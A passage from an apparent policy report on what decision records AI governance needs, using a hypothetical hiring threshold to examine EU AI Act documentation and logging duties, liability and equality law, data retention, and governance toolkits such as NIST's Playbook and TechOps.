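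Evidence on the format comes mainly from software projects, and most of it concerns whether developers like it and keep using it. Cognitect reported that six to ten developers had worked on projects with such records over about three months, and that all of them appreciated the context. Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026), in *One Size Fits All?*, compared five templates. Two of the researchers scored all five, then gave the two best to 33 software engineering students. Nygard's template got a better overall score than MADR, which is more structured. The score combined how easily students identified a template's parts, how quickly they could fill it in and whether they would recommend it. The students did not have to reconstruct an old decision from someone else's record, as a reviewer would need to.

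*Context Matters* (2026) cites a study by Buchgeher and colleagues of more than 900 code repositories, about half of which contained fewer than five decision records. The researchers suspect that many teams tried the format and dropped it, though some projects may have had only a few decisions worth recording. An earlier survey of 2,000 open-source projects, which Nogueira and colleagues summarise, found that developers rarely recorded the reasons for their architecture.

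The architecture decision record also suits a team that can revisit its own choices whenever it likes, which an applicant cannot do. Brandes notes that it has no place to record the authority or rule that settled the matter, the limits of the decision, or how anyone outside the team could challenge it.

### Four uses and ten questions

Brandes looks at the point where an open question turns into an official status such as "accepted", "released" or "approved". People tend to read too much into these words. A manager who sees that 0.70 is the "approved threshold" may assume that somebody approved it as fair.

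Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if its contents are true and a reader can do four things using only the record and the items it cites. The reader must be able to explain why the decision-maker assigned the status, and to bound that status by seeing what people may rely on it for and where it stops applying. The reader must also be able to re-derive the decision from the same material and rule, or see exactly why nobody could, and to challenge the decision.

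Ten questions follow from these uses. Brandes argues for each one with a removal test, asking which use becomes impossible if a record answers only the other nine. The table gives the questions in simplified wording, the uses each one serves, and an answer for the graduate scheme. The answers in the right-hand column together form the sufficient record, provided they are all true.

| Question | Uses | Entry for the threshold |
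|---|---|---|
| What did someone propose, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The recruitment manager proposed an interview threshold of 0.70. |
| Why was the matter still open? | Explain, bound | 0.60 was also workable. It gives a ratio of 0.85 but needs 376 interviews. The data analyst preferred it. |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Scores of all 1,000 applicants from model version 2.3, pass counts by group at both thresholds, and the interview budget. |
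| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The head of recruitment, on 4 March. |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Hiring policy lets the head set the threshold to fit the budget, but requires written reasons for any ratio below 0.80. The budget covers 260 interviews. The head accepted a ratio of 0.67 to stay within it. |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | 0.70 is approved for this year's graduate scheme only, until 30 June. |
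| What does the status not establish? | Bound | That the threshold is fair or lawful, or that people scoring 0.60 to 0.69 would do the job less well. |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The model version and the interview budget stay the same. |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Re-derive | Anyone with the score file can repeat the counts. The judgment that the saving justified the lower ratio is the head's own. |
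| Where, and on what grounds, can someone challenge it? | Challenge | Applicants can write to the director of personnel, who took no part, about wrong data or unequal treatment. The director can reopen the shortlist. |

A team does not need to do this for every decision. Brandes considers an ordinary log entry enough if nothing was open to dispute. The effort makes sense where people who took no part in a decision will rely on it, and where reading too much into it could do damage.

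None of the ten questions explicitly covers rejected alternatives. The table gives 0.60 as part of the reason the matter was still open, but a team could answer the question about why it was open with "no agreed threshold existed" and never name another option. A separate question about alternatives would be safer for choices like this one.

### What a reviewer can do with the fuller record

With the fuller record, the reviewer can explain that the head of recruitment knew the ratio would fall to 0.67 and accepted this to save 116 interviews. She can also tell that the approval doesn't cover using 0.70 to hire store managers, or keeping it after the chain installs a new version of the model.

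She re-derives the figures by dividing 80 by 400 and 180 by 600, then dividing the first result by the second to get 0.67. She may then compare the thresholds and find that the higher one removes 60 of group A's 240 interviews (25%) and 56 of group B's 136 (about 41%).

She can also challenge the recorded reason. The head wanted 260 interviews, but the chain didn't need a threshold of 0.70 to get them. It could have drawn 260 names at random from the 376 people who scored at least 0.60. On average, that would have produced about 166 interviews for group A and 94 for group B, and kept the ratio at about 0.85. The chain might reply that people with higher scores make better managers, but it would need evidence because, according to the record, the approval did not establish this.

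A reviewer with only "threshold 0.70" and the saved scores could repeat the arithmetic, but she would not know that the purpose was to reduce the number of interviews. The chain could then supply whatever purpose best fitted the number.

The fuller record does not make the decision good. It might even be the most damaging document in a discrimination case, because it proves that the head knew about the ratio. A firm worried about being sued may therefore prefer the settings file.

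### What software can check

Toolkits increasingly come as software that prevents users from saving a form with blank fields, so it matters how much of a record's quality software can assess. Brandes distinguishes four properties that people easily confuse.

Conformance means that the record has the right structure, its fields are filled in and its parts are consistent with each other. Software can check this. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use. "The threshold balances efficiency and fairness" fills the field for reasons but is too vague to use. Fidelity means that the record is true, for example that the head of recruitment did make the decision, and for the reason given. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but it may document a bad decision. Similarly, the EU Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate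 reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

To test how many faults software would catch, Brandes wrote three synthetic records: one about a disputed data label, one about the release of an image and one about a change in a clinical trial registry. Brandes then made 164 copies, each with a single fault. The simplest check was schema validation, in which a program compares a record with a specification of the fields it must have.

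| Fault introduced | Defective copies | Rejected by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| A required part deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer to one of the questions emptied | 60 | 0 |
| A field required for that type of decision deleted | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts made to contradict each other | 30 | 0 |

The totals depend on how many faults of each kind Brandes chose to make, so they don't show how often validation would catch errors in real files. A more informative result is that one record still passed after Brandes reduced its entries to the emptiest values the schema allowed, leaving no claim, rule, reasons or route of challenge.

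Three stricter checks caught the remaining faults, which were empty answers, missing specialist fields and contradictions. They were bound to, because Brandes designed each check to catch one of these kinds of fault. They would not have caught vague answers. The five example records that came with the schema passed every check, although a template had generated them and all five used the same wording to explain how to challenge each decision.

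Brandes also built two records to show the limits of such checks. In one, Brandes rewrote the data-label decision so that a disputed label appeared unanimous, and the false record passed every check. A reader could have exposed it only by comparing it with something the decision-maker did not write, such as the labelling platform's log. According to Brandes, the checks in *TRACE* (2026), a format for recording the reasoning of AI agents, also test whether fields are consistent but cannot test whether they are true. Some practitioners surveyed by Chappidi and colleagues described coworkers falsifying records.

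The other record accurately described a wrong decision. The system had applied a rule to a change made before a clinical trial started, but the rule covered only changes made after the start. Software detected no problem, but a human reader could find the mistake by checking the dates in the record against the rule, and could also see where to send an objection.

### A comparison with published statements of reasons

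Brandes wrote the schema, the test records and the faults, and wrote the questions with the schema in view. A format designed by other people makes a fairer test. One such format is the statement of reasons, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host online content to give users when they restrict a post or an account. Online platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in mid-November 2026.

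Brandes compared the database's 35 fields with the ten questions. The fields can hold full answers to four: what material the platform considered, who decided, under which rule, and what restriction resulted. They can hold partial answers to two more, which are what someone claimed about the content and what the decision does not establish. They have no place for the other four, which are why the matter was open, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, and how to challenge it.

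The public version of the statement does not explain how to challenge a decision, but the Act requires platforms to explain the available remedies in the statement they send to the user. Brandes did not examine the statements sent to users. The omission matters mainly to researchers and regulators who see only the public version.

Brandes also read 25 real statements, each from a different platform, to see whether the free text made up for the missing fields. Only two touched on any of the four questions without a field. One described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which at least hints that the matter was open. The other told a holiday-let host that updating some registration details would lift the restriction.

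Platforms also left fields without a useful answer. The form has a field for why the content breaks the rule, and Brandes had expected most platforms to answer it in full. In 18 of the 25 statements, no free text explained why. Partway through, Brandes adopted a stricter reading that does not count a phrase such as "Photo Quality Issue" as a specific reason, which raises the number to 24. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty".

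These figures call for some caution because a language model graded the statements, Brandes checked its grades, and no independent human coder was involved. In addition, 23 of the 25 statements came from a single day. They also concern decisions about online content, many of them routine, so the proportions may not hold for hiring or credit. The "VIDE" entry doesn't depend on a coder's interpretation, and users of any toolkit with compulsory fields could get around them in the same way.

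None of these tests involved readers. Brandes argues that people could explain, bound, re-derive and challenge a decision better with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one, but has not measured this.

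## What the law requires to be recorded

Suppose the supermarket chain sets its interview threshold at 0.70 in January 2028, a month after the AI Act's duties for hiring tools begin. The Act will require extensive documentation of the scoring tool, a log of its operation and an explanation for rejected applicants who ask for one. It will not require the chain to record why it chose 0.70 over 0.60, because it requires reasons mainly from providers, and the chain chose the threshold as a deployer. If the chain had built the tool itself, it would also be the provider and would probably have to justify the threshold as a design choice.

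*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, contains most of the articles that require records. The table lists them with Articles 73 and 86, which cover incidents and explanations.

| Record | Who writes it | Who may read it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment that a listed system is not high-risk (Article 6(4)) | Provider | National authorities, on request | None stated |
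| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Authorities and outside assessors, within the technical documentation | 10 years |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Authorities and outside assessors | 10 years |
| Logs (Article 12) | The system, automatically | Whoever controls them; authorities, on request | Six months |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Provider | Authorities and, where involved, outside assessors | 10 years |
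| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | The authority that receives the results | None stated |
| Serious incident report (Article 73) | Provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | The authority that receives it | None stated |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | The affected person | None stated |

An authority must give reasons when it asks a provider for documents or logs, and must treat what it learns as confidential. A deployer receives the instructions for use, but the Act gives it no right to the technical documentation.

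Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents if their work requires it. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the amendment, they must ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. That authority then gets any documents it lacks from the provider or deployer. Affected people, such as a rejected applicant, may complain to the same authority under Article 85, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an unofficial copy with notes. A complaint can start a similar process, but the applicant will not see the file.

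### What a provider records before release

A provider may conclude that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment before releasing the system, register the system, and give the assessment to an authority on request. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, so a CV-ranking tool could hardly rely on it. The duty to hand over the assessment implies a duty to keep it, but Article 18, which requires providers to keep other documents for ten years, does not list the assessment.

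Article 9 requires a documented risk management process throughout a high-risk system's life. The provider must identify the risks of normal use, evaluate them together with the risks of foreseeable misuse, add what it learns from systems already in use, and adopt measures in response. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand. A reader with dated documents can then check whether the provider chose limits such as the fairness cut-offs discussed earlier before or after seeing the results.

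The process ends in a judgment that the residual risk is acceptable. Article 9 does not specify who must make that judgment. Article 17 partly addresses this by requiring a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures covering thirteen subjects. One is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A reader could learn from the two documents together which post had the authority to accept a risk, but not necessarily who held that post at the time or what objections colleagues raised.

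The technical documentation under Article 11 comes closest to a decision record. Annex IV requires it to include a general description of the system, an account of how the provider developed and tested the system, the risk management system, later changes and the plan for monitoring after sale. According to Springlex's *Annex IV Technical documentation referred to in Article 11(1)*, an unofficial copy, the provider must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The provider must also state what the system is designed to optimise for and describe its decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions for meeting the Act's requirements.

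For the ranking tool, this should produce an explanation of why a "good hire" is defined as someone whose manager rates them highly after one year. Few other legal texts require software developers to explain so much of their reasoning.

The wording still permits a sparse record, because it does not mention rejected alternatives or who made each design choice. The clause on trade-offs covers technical ways of complying with the Act, such as giving up some accuracy to make a model easier to interpret. It does not obviously cover a trade-off between the cost of interviews and equal selection rates, even one made by the provider.

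Article 11 also requires the file to demonstrate that the system complies, so its writer has a reason to present each choice as sound and little reason to record a colleague's doubts. The provider must keep the file up to date, and Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes, but neither Article 11 nor Annex IV expressly requires the provider to keep each superseded version. A reviewer looking into a rejection from 2028 needs the file as it stood in 2028. Nygard's practice of keeping superseded decision records would meet this need with almost no extra work.

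The ten years run from the date the provider placed the system on the market or put it into service, not from its last use. If the chain starts using a tool in January 2028 and still uses an unmodified copy in February 2038, the provider may already have discarded the file.

### Records from a system in use

Article 12, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The log must support traceability to a degree appropriate to the system's purpose. To do this, it must help people spot situations that create a risk or amount to a substantial modification, and monitor the system both after sale and in operation.

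Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Data protection law can change that minimum. Banks must keep their logs with the other documentation that financial services law requires.

Suppose the chain rejects an applicant on 10 March 2028, using a tool that its provider released in December 2027. If six months is a suitable period for keeping a hiring tool's logs, the chain may delete her log entry in September 2028. The provider must keep the design file for ten years, until December 2037. If she complains two years after her rejection, an authority could read how the tool weighs gaps in a CV, but nobody might be able to find out what score it gave her.

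The Act separately requires reports of serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool can qualify. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the distributor or importer and the authorities.

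Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is generally 15 days after it learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule protects the system as evidence but does not mention the logs, which an investigator would usually want too.

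### What deployers write and what affected people receive

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank that scores borrowers must therefore write an assessment, but a supermarket chain that scores job applicants need not.

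The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the bank will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the EU's AI Office must develop. If circumstances change, the bank must update the information. The listed requirements do not include an explanation of why the bank considers the remaining risks worth taking.

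The supermarket chain may have to write a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The assessment must address whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which might lead its writer to discuss the threshold. The GDPR does not specifically require the assessment to give reasons for choosing one threshold over another.

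The chain has to write the explanation required by Article 86 without the provider's technical documentation. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to include information that helps deployers interpret the output, but only "where applicable". If the instructions describe the score as a measure of "overall suitability", the chain may have little more to pass on.

Data protection law already goes further for some decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a telephone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a firm can dispute it by arguing that a human made the final choice. The firm will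 then need a record of what that person did.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The reason given in its recitals is the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities.

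The postponement covers the duties to document, log and assess, but not Articles 73 and 86, which are in another chapter. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) argues that this opens a gap. The right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logs and technical documentation that could support an explanation will not be compulsory until December 2027.

The gap may be narrower than Mahale suggests, because the amendment also postponed Article 6, which makes listed systems high-risk. An employer who received a request today could reply that the applicant's right exists but does not yet apply to any hiring tool, because none counts as high-risk in law.

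Some systems may never come under the record duties. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market on the starting date, unless their design later changes significantly. A recital in the European Union's amendment explains that one unit on the market is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If a firm sells the first copy of a ranking tool on 1 December 2027, it can go on selling the same design for years without the Act's technical documentation. The exemption also covers other operators, so the chain that buys a copy would not have to keep its logs under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

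This exemption rewards providers for leaving a design unchanged, even though the law is meant to get them to correct faults. But commercial pressure to update AI products is strong, so many tools will probably lose the exemption within a few years. A hospital or employer that wants the records sooner can ask for them in its purchase contract.

The original Act provided for a simplified technical documentation form for small and medium-sized enterprises. The amendment extends it to small mid-caps, firms that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. The Commission has to produce the form, and outside assessors must accept it. The elements of Annex IV remain compulsory, but the form could leave little room for the rationale. If it allowed only two lines for "key design choices", it would satisfy the new rule but lose most of what makes Annex IV useful. Small and medium-sized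 firms without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system, an option previously limited to the very smallest firms.

The amendment deletes two items from the public register entry for systems that a provider has assessed as not high-risk, one of which was a short summary of the grounds for the assessment. The provider must still document the assessment and register the system. Journalists and researchers will still be able to see in the register which exception a provider relied on, but not the provider's reasons. Authorities can still get those reasons by requesting the full assessment.

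Other changes add to what authorities and firms can obtain. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and Article 25 now specifies what the original provider must share: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The AI Office can order a firm to keep all the data and documents needed to assess the compliance of systems the Office supervises directly, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same company. Such an order could stop the firm from deleting logs after six months.

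By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, and which of the Act's duties it can therefore limit for product manufacturers. The maker of the tumour-detection program is already allowed to combine its AI file with its medical device file, but it doesn't yet know whether it can leave parts of the AI file out.

### Why a lawful file may not explain one decision

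Article 12 sets the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. That log must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which images led to a match, and who verified the results. For hiring, credit and medical devices, the Act describes only what the log should help people do.

A provider of a ranking tool therefore has to decide whether to log the score, the model version, the threshold in force, the CV text as the system parsed it, and what the recruiter saw. A log of errors and version changes might be enough to show that the tool was working normally, but not why it ranked one applicant forty-eighth. Both a provider defending a short log and an authority demanding a longer one can cite the phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose".

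Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project, covers AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft, covers logging together with transparency and human oversight. As of October 2026 neither was a harmonised standard, so neither gave providers a presumption of conformity. A finished international standard has that effect only after the EU adopts it as a European standard and publishes its reference in the Official Journal. Until then, a provider can use a draft's list of events but cannot rely on it as proof of compliance.

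The technical documentation describes the system in general, so it need not show whether length of service, a misread date or the recruiter's haste decided a particular case. For a simple scoring model, an engineer can often work this out by running the saved CV through the saved version of the model again. This is harder for AI agents, because they work in a series of steps and each step can produce a different result on another run.

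Mahale illustrates the difficulty with a four-step mathematical model of such an agent. Step 2 fetches information and step 4 acts on it, while steps 1 and 3 have no effect on the result. The first three steps each come out as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 copies step 2 nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise. The result is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the disputed run both came out as 1, so the result was 1.

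An investigator could measure a step's influence by redrawing it and every later step, then comparing the new average result with the original. Redrawing step 2 lowers the average from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing step 1, which is irrelevant, also lowers it to 0.5 because step 2 is redrawn too, so the method cannot distinguish the step that mattered from one that did nothing.

She gets a better answer if she reuses the original random draws for the later steps. Redrawing step 1 then leaves the result at 1, while redrawing step 2 still lowers the average to 0.5. To do this she needs a record of the random draws, which Article 12 does not mention. Even with that record, the method fails in about one run in ten. In those runs, step 4 reverses its input and the two routes from step 2 to the result cancel out, so step 2 appears to have had no influence even though it was the decisive step.

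Mahale also compared this approach with an earlier rule for finding the point at which the outcome became fixed. The two methods gave different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs, and both answers are defensible because they address different questions. An explanation under Article 86 could therefore be honest and still mislead a reader who did not know which question it answered. The example proves that some sets of records are insufficient in principle, but it does not show how often the problem arises in practice, because Mahale did not test a live system.

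The necessary information may also belong to another company. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine a hypothetical hiring system. The system uses another firm's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. The provider of the hiring system is responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs for its own file. The deployer then finds it harder to oversee the system, which eventually affects the applicant.

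The Act requires the two firms to agree in writing what information and access the model's supplier will provide. This helps a large bank more than a small recruitment firm, which may have to accept whatever contract it is offered. Punzi and colleagues found these gaps by comparing the legal texts with their scenario, so their work shows where information could be missing but not how often suppliers refuse to provide it.

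### When a firm does not disclose its records

A court can obtain records that an applicant or patient cannot. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) sets out what happens when a defendant does not hand them over. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

A patient whose cancer went untreated after the tumour-detection program missed it must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the program was defective, though the manufacturer may try to rebut this. The patient must still prove that she suffered harm and that the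 defect caused it, although the court can presume causation if the harm is typical of such a defect.

Disclosure may not help a patient who can't understand the documents. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the court must presume the defect or link once the patient shows that it is likely. A large but unintelligible file therefore protects a manufacturer less than it might expect.

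People can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Discrimination or purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to a claim, so most rejected applicants and borrowers cannot claim under it. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in other kinds of claim, but withdrew it in 2025.

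Applicants have to rely on equality law, under which a lack of information can count against the employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU Court of Justice considered a pay system that employees could not understand. If women showed that they earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant had no right to see the employer's file on the person it hired, but that a refusal to disclose anything could be one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

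If a national court took the graduate scheme's unequal pass rates as evidence of possible discrimination, the chain would have to justify its threshold. That would be much easier if it had recorded good reasons when it set the threshold.

### Whether disclosure discourages candour

People may write less honestly if they expect an opponent to read what they write. The fuller record of the graduate-scheme threshold could hurt the chain in court. The next year, its lawyer may therefore advise the team to discuss the selection-rate ratio by telephone and record only "threshold reviewed and approved".

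A rule meant to help with redress could lead to the loss of evidence and also weaken prevention. The data analyst who preferred 0.60 might stop objecting in writing, and a manager can ignore a spoken remark more easily than a written objection.

EU aviation law limits the use of safety reports against the people who file them, because pilots and engineers who fear punishment might not report their mistakes. The AI Act protects whistleblowers and business secrets, but it has no comparable protection for candid internal notes.

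Supporters of disclosure answer that silence is also risky. A provider cannot lawfully write nothing, because Annex IV requires it to record its rationale. According to Eduverse, breaches of most duties under the Act carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a product liability case, the court presumes against a defendant that hides a document, and an employer with an opaque system may bear the burden of proof in a discrimination case. A truthful record can also protect a firm that had good reasons for its decisions.

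This reply is more convincing when a provider has recorded nothing than when it has recorded something bland. A provider that writes "the threshold balances efficiency and fairness" has supplied a rationale of sorts, and the Product Liability Directive reaches only evidence at the defendant's disposal, which excludes a fuller explanation that nobody wrote down. Penalties may not deter outright deception much either. The maximum fine for giving an authority misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which is lower than the maximum for many of the breaches a firm might want to conceal.

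A record made largely of facts would be less exposed to this pressure. It is harder to be vague about fairness when the record must state which thresholds the team tried, how many people in each group passed, who decided and when. A reviewer can check most of these entries against the saved scores and settings. The reasons would remain vulnerable to careful drafting. Lawmakers could also protect reports of near misses from disclosure, as in aviation, while leaving records of actual decisions open to it, but they would have to prevent firms from putting everything embarrassing into the protected reports.

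### The pull towards keeping less

Data protection law gives firms a legitimate reason to delete records. The GDPR allows an organisation to hold only the personal data its purposes require, and only for as long as they require it. A detailed log of hiring decisions may contain the CVs, scores and career gaps of thousands of rejected applicants. Keeping it for ten years in case one of them complains would expose all the others to the risk of leaks and misuse.

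The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR sets a single period that fits every complaint, so a firm that keeps logs for longer must justify this by its purpose for keeping them. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that someone needs for a legal claim. This helps once a dispute is expected, but an applicant may not suspect discrimination until long after the routine deletion date.

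To test for bias, a firm may need some of the data that the GDPR protects most strictly. For example, it needs to know people's ethnic origin to compare selection rates between ethnic groups. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the 2026 amendment added, allows providers and deployers to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. They must also record why they needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

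As a result, a later auditor may find good reasons for running a test but be unable to repeat it. Much of this loss is avoidable, because the useful findings can often be recorded without names. The chain can delete each applicant's ethnic origin and still record how many people in each group passed. The reasons for a threshold contain hardly any personal data beyond the names of the staff involved. Data minimisation therefore does little to excuse a failure to keep decision records, although it is a strong reason to limit how long individual logs are kept. A firm can also suspend the deletion of an applicant's data as soon as she complains.

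California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They require employers to keep applications, selection criteria and data from such systems for four years after the record is made or the employment decision is taken, whichever is later. The data include the system's inputs and outputs, and the data a developer used to customise it for that employer. In a discrimination case, a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, or the lack of it, as well as the quality of the tests and how the employer responded to the results.

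The California rule requires employers to preserve records they created or received. It does not require anyone to write a rationale, and it has nothing like the detailed list in Annex IV. If an applicant in California complained two years after her rejection, the employer should still have her score, but might have no explanation of why the tool produced it. In the EU, the provider should have an explanation of the tool's design, but the employer might have lawfully deleted her score.

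## What five governance toolkits ask people to write down

The AI Act will not make the supermarket chain record why it chose an interview threshold of 0.70, but a governance toolkit might if it includes a prompt for the reason.

Such prompts vary a good deal across five toolkits. Two are American: the Playbook for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and an accountability framework from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Singapore's government developed AI Verify. In Germany, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and the University of Bonn produced an assessment catalogue for AI applications. TechOps, a set of templates by researchers in industry and universities, starts from the AI Act's documentation duties.

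### How the toolkits work

NIST's Playbook has four parts. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers a system's purpose and setting, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to risks. Each part lists outcomes, such as documenting the risks that remain after mitigation. For each outcome, the Playbook provides background reading, suggested actions and questions to answer in the organisation's records. Users decide which of these to adopt. NIST calls the Playbook "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". NIST is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards, so some of the suggested actions and questions may change.

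Some of the toolkits' suggestions come close to covering the choices behind a hiring tool. NIST's *Map* suggests documenting how a team builds an index for something that can't be observed directly, such as "hireability". A provider whose ranking tool measures a good hire by a manager's rating after one year would have to write that down if it followed this suggestion.

Other prompts are about rules for the whole organisation. NIST's *Govern* lists 13 subjects for documentation policies to cover, including the business justification for a system, its assumptions and any "evaluated alternative approaches". NIST's *Manage* comes closer to individual decisions. One of its suggestions is to "Document the basis for decisions made relative to tradeoffs" between a system's risks, its opportunities and qualities such as fairness.

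GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out 31 practices under the headings of governance, data, performance and monitoring. It is meant for auditors and the organisations they examine. The organisation answers questions about each practice, such as "What justifications, if any, has the entity provided" for the system's assumptions, boundaries and limitations. An auditor then collects and checks the relevant documents and interviews the people involved. To audit responsibilities, for example, the auditor gathers organisation charts and board charters, then interviews managers and other staff to find out whether they understand who has authority over what.

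*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides separate templates for data, models and applications. A team copies the ones it needs into a repository (a shared store that keeps every version of a file), fills them in using comments and examples as a guide, and can then publish them as linked web pages. Developers who reuse a dataset or model can add what they are using it for in a "Known Usages" section. *TechOps* recommends treating each version of a document as unchangeable, which would preserve superseded versions that the AI Act does not expressly require providers to keep.

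One of their completed examples describes ALiSNet, a model that extracts customers' silhouettes from photos so that an online retailer can recommend clothing sizes. According to the documentation, the model performs well regardless of gender and skin tone, but its accuracy differs detectably between body shapes. Even for the shapes with the largest errors, the average error was smaller than the typical error of a trained person with a tape measure. Developers who use the model can see from this that they should test their whole system on different body shapes, because small errors may grow as they pass through the system's other parts.

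A decision record would also include who judged the difference small enough to release the model. The example provides little evidence of how an outsider would cope with the template, because Loosley had worked on the retailer's own fairness evaluation.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is the English version of a Fraunhofer catalogue published in German in 2021. The user follows a fixed sequence, starting with a profile of the application and its intended context. The next step is to analyse how much protection is required in each of six dimensions of trustworthiness: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the user then sets objectives for particular risks and criteria for meeting them. The measures come next, each marked as calling for documentation,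 a test or a process. Finally, the user assesses each risk overall, summarises each dimension and makes an assessment across all six.

The order helps a later reader. If the graduate-scheme team had written down a fairness criterion before choosing its measures, a reviewer could compare what the team wanted with what it accepted. The entries would need dates, though, because a team can fill in the criterion after choosing the measures.

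AI Verify tests a model with software and also includes process checks, in which a company answers questions about its practices and points to supporting documents. Software can calculate that a threshold of 0.70 gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.67, but somebody at the chain has to explain why that ratio was acceptable.

### Seven questions about a decision

The table shows what the NIST, GAO and TechOps toolkits ask for on seven points that a reviewer of the graduate-scheme threshold would want to know. "Explicit" means that the toolkit asks for the item directly. "Partial" means that it asks for something related, and "add" introduces what a careful user would have to supply without being asked. The table does not cover AI Verify or the Fraunhofer catalogue, which may or may not have the same gaps.

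| Point | NIST | GAO | TechOps, by Lucaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice made | Explicit for responses to serious risks and for uses outside the intended purpose | Explicit for key design choices | Explicit for design, training and deployment |
| Alternatives rejected | Explicit for alternative approaches; add why each one lost | Partial: comparison with conventional methods, and sensitive variables left out; add other options | None described; add the options and why each one lost |
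| Reasons | Explicit for trade-offs | Explicit for assumptions, limitations and the division of data into training and test sets; add reasons for other choices | Partial: trade-offs over fairness; add other reasons |
| Person who approved | Partial: approval policies and responsible roles; add name and date | Partial: roles and delegated authority; add name and date | Partial: responsible contacts and a history of edits; add approver and date |
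| Residual risk accepted | Explicit | Partial: risk tolerance for using the system; add the particular risk accepted | Partial: risks and the measures against them; add what remains and who accepted it |
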